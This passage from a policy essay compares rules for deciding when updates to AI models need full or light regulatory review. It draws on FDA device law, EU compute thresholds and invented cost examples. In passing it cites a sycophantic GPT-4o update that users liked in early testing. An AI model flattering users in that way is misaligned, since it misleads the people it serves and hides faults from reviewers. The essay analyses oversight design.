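The main objection is that an old model soon becomes a poor standard. A reviewer learns little about the risks of a model that works alone for days by comparing it with one that can barely use a web browser. A regulator could let the developer replace the fixed model after each full review. Replacing it after a light review would again let small changes add up to a large one without a full review.

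### Full review after a set time or amount of change

Anthropic and Google DeepMind used to combine a time limit with a limit on accumulated progress, and a regulator could do the same. For example, it could require a full review every six months, or sooner if the certified leakage of successive updates added up to 10%. If each update had a certified leakage of 2%, a developer would reach that total after five updates.

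In the invented example from the previous section, a full review costs $1 million and a light one costs $200,000. Giving one of the established developer's seven updates a full review instead of a light one would add $800,000 to the developer's yearly bill of $6.4 million.

The objection is that neither the calendar nor the total amount of change is a good measure of danger. The sycophantic GPT-4o update went wrong within days, while a harmless product would get two unnecessary full reviews a year. The total also gives a new preference for the letter C the same weight as a new willingness to help with a cyberattack.

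*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes requiring new process when an update to a government agency's AI system amounts to amending the rule that the system applies. If a benefits agency's software began rejecting seasonal workers whom it used to accept, that would plausibly qualify, even if they were only 1% of applicants. But someone has to notice the change and judge whether it amends the rule, which is much harder than counting the applicants affected.

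### Withdrawing a reference product when someone finds a defect

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers six months to respond when a safe reference model loses its status, but the FDA has no similar rule for devices with a recalled predicate.

Requiring a check of every such device for the same defect would make more sense than taking them all off the market, since most will probably never have a Class I recall of their own. This recommendation is an inference from the recall studies. Such a check would suit AI well, because a developer that discovers a new way to trick one model can try it on all the related models within days, whereas a hip implant's failure rate takes years to appear.

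Regulators would need a register showing which product relied on which reference, and enough staff to deal with many checks at once.

The strongest argument against the rule is that it could discourage developers from reporting flaws. A developer that reported a flaw in its flagship would have to recheck every model compared with it. A regulator could give developers more time if they report their own flaws, but this would be hard to justify for a dangerous flaw that criminals could already exploit.

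### A separate route for new designs

US law already has a version of this for breakthrough devices. The U.S. Code requires the FDA to assign a team with a leader who knows the subject. The agency and the company may also agree early in the process on which data to collect, and may put the design of a clinical trial in writing. That written agreement binds both sides unless they change it together or the FDA finds a substantial scientific problem and meets the company to discuss it. Under the Code, none of this lowers the standard of evidence.

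Stern found that makers of first-of-a-kind devices didn't know which data the FDA would want. Early advice addresses this problem. Similarly, the developer of a diffusion language model could agree with evaluators on test settings and monitoring methods before finishing the model. If the model passed the tests, the developer could release it to a small group first and then to everyone.

A staged release finds common problems much more reliably than rare ones. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 1,000 users and about a 95% chance among the first 30,000. The developer also has to look for the right problem, which user approval may not reveal. When OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on a small group of users, they liked it.

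This route needs experienced reviewers, who are scarce, and reviewing new designs would leave them less time for updates that may be riskier. Companies might also exaggerate the novelty of ordinary products to get a dedicated team, the reverse of Boeing's effort to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They would have less incentive to do this if the route offered advice without a shortcut through review.

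### Public tests and shared reference models

A newcomer has no older model of its own for comparison, but a public body could supply one by fully assessing an open model and publishing the results, along with the training information other developers need. Alternatively, it could publish tests and pass marks, so that developers wouldn't need a reference model. Both ideas are inferences from the "sufficient visibility" problem in the EU's Code, though OpenAI's release of its datasets for measuring readable reasoning is a step toward public tests.

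Tests would probably help newcomers more than a shared reference model. A competitive new model would soon outscore the reference, so the public body would have to keep replacing it with stronger ones, and publishing the weights of a very capable model carries risks.

Public tests have a different weakness because developers can train for them. A partial solution is to publish some questions and keep others secret, as Usama and Qadir did when they held back 11,951 questions for a final check. The public body would then have to run the secret questions itself and write new ones as old ones leaked. Taxpayers or the industry would pay for this, and established companies could use the tests too.

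### Four changes under three rules

Suppose a developer has a fully reviewed model that took 3×10^25 FLOP to train. It plans four releases. (The developer and its results are invented, though several figures come from the experiments described above.)

- A narrow fine-tune on medical questions uses less than a millionth of the original compute. It also changes 10% of the model's nonmedical answers.
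- An edit to the system prompt asks for shorter replies. It uses no training compute and lowers the success rate on coding tasks from 80% to 77%.
- A version update uses 1.2×10^25 FLOP, 40% of the original compute. Success in long simulated cyberattacks rises from 27% to 59%.
- A model with a new architecture, trained from scratch with 4×10^24 FLOP, completes 2% of a set of hacking tasks. The reviewed model completes 40%.

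The predicate-style rule requires full review if a product has a new purpose or its technology raises new safety questions. Other significant changes get a light review, and minor ones get none. This roughly follows the FDA's rules for changes to 510(k) devices.

The compute rule requires full review for a new model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or for an update that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Both thresholds come from the EU, but unlike the EU, the rule applies the one-third threshold to the original developer.

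The effects rule requires a light review of every release, with tests against the last fully reviewed model. It requires a full review if a dangerous ability improves by more than five points or if more than 5% of answers change outside a declared area.

| Release | Predicate-style rule | Compute rule | Effects rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical fine-tune | Light | None | Full |
| System prompt edit | None | None | Light |
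| Version update | Light | Full | Full |
| New architecture | Full | None | Light, after checking that the tests work |

The rules conflict on every change except the prompt edit, which doesn't need a full review under any of them. The predicate-style rule requires a full review of the least dangerous model but only a light review of the update that improved the model's hacking, because its purpose and kind of technology haven't changed. The compute rule catches that update but misses the fine-tune. According to Afdideh and colleagues, the scholars Hacker and Holweg similarly argue that the EU's threshold may miss techniques such as editing individual facts, which can change a model substantially with almost no compute.

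Slightly different numbers would change the table. If the version update had used 10% of the original compute, the compute rule would have missed it. If the new architecture had completed 15% of the hacking tasks, as in the earlier example of unreliable tests, the effects rule should require a full review. A prompt edit that told the model to obey every request could be dangerous, and only the effects rule would require testing it.

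The effects rule is also the most expensive. At the invented prices used above, reviewing the four releases would cost $2.4 million under this rule, $1.4 million under the predicate-style rule, and $1 million under the compute rule. The fine-tune accounts for $1 million of the $2.4 million. The developer could avoid most of that $1 million by adding Usama and Qadir's penalty during training, or by having reviewers examine only the nonmedical answers that changed.

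The results also depend on how good the tests are. The developer would need to test each version on about 2,900 separate tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in coding success from 80% to 77%. Anthropic's test suite was too narrow to detect a similar drop.
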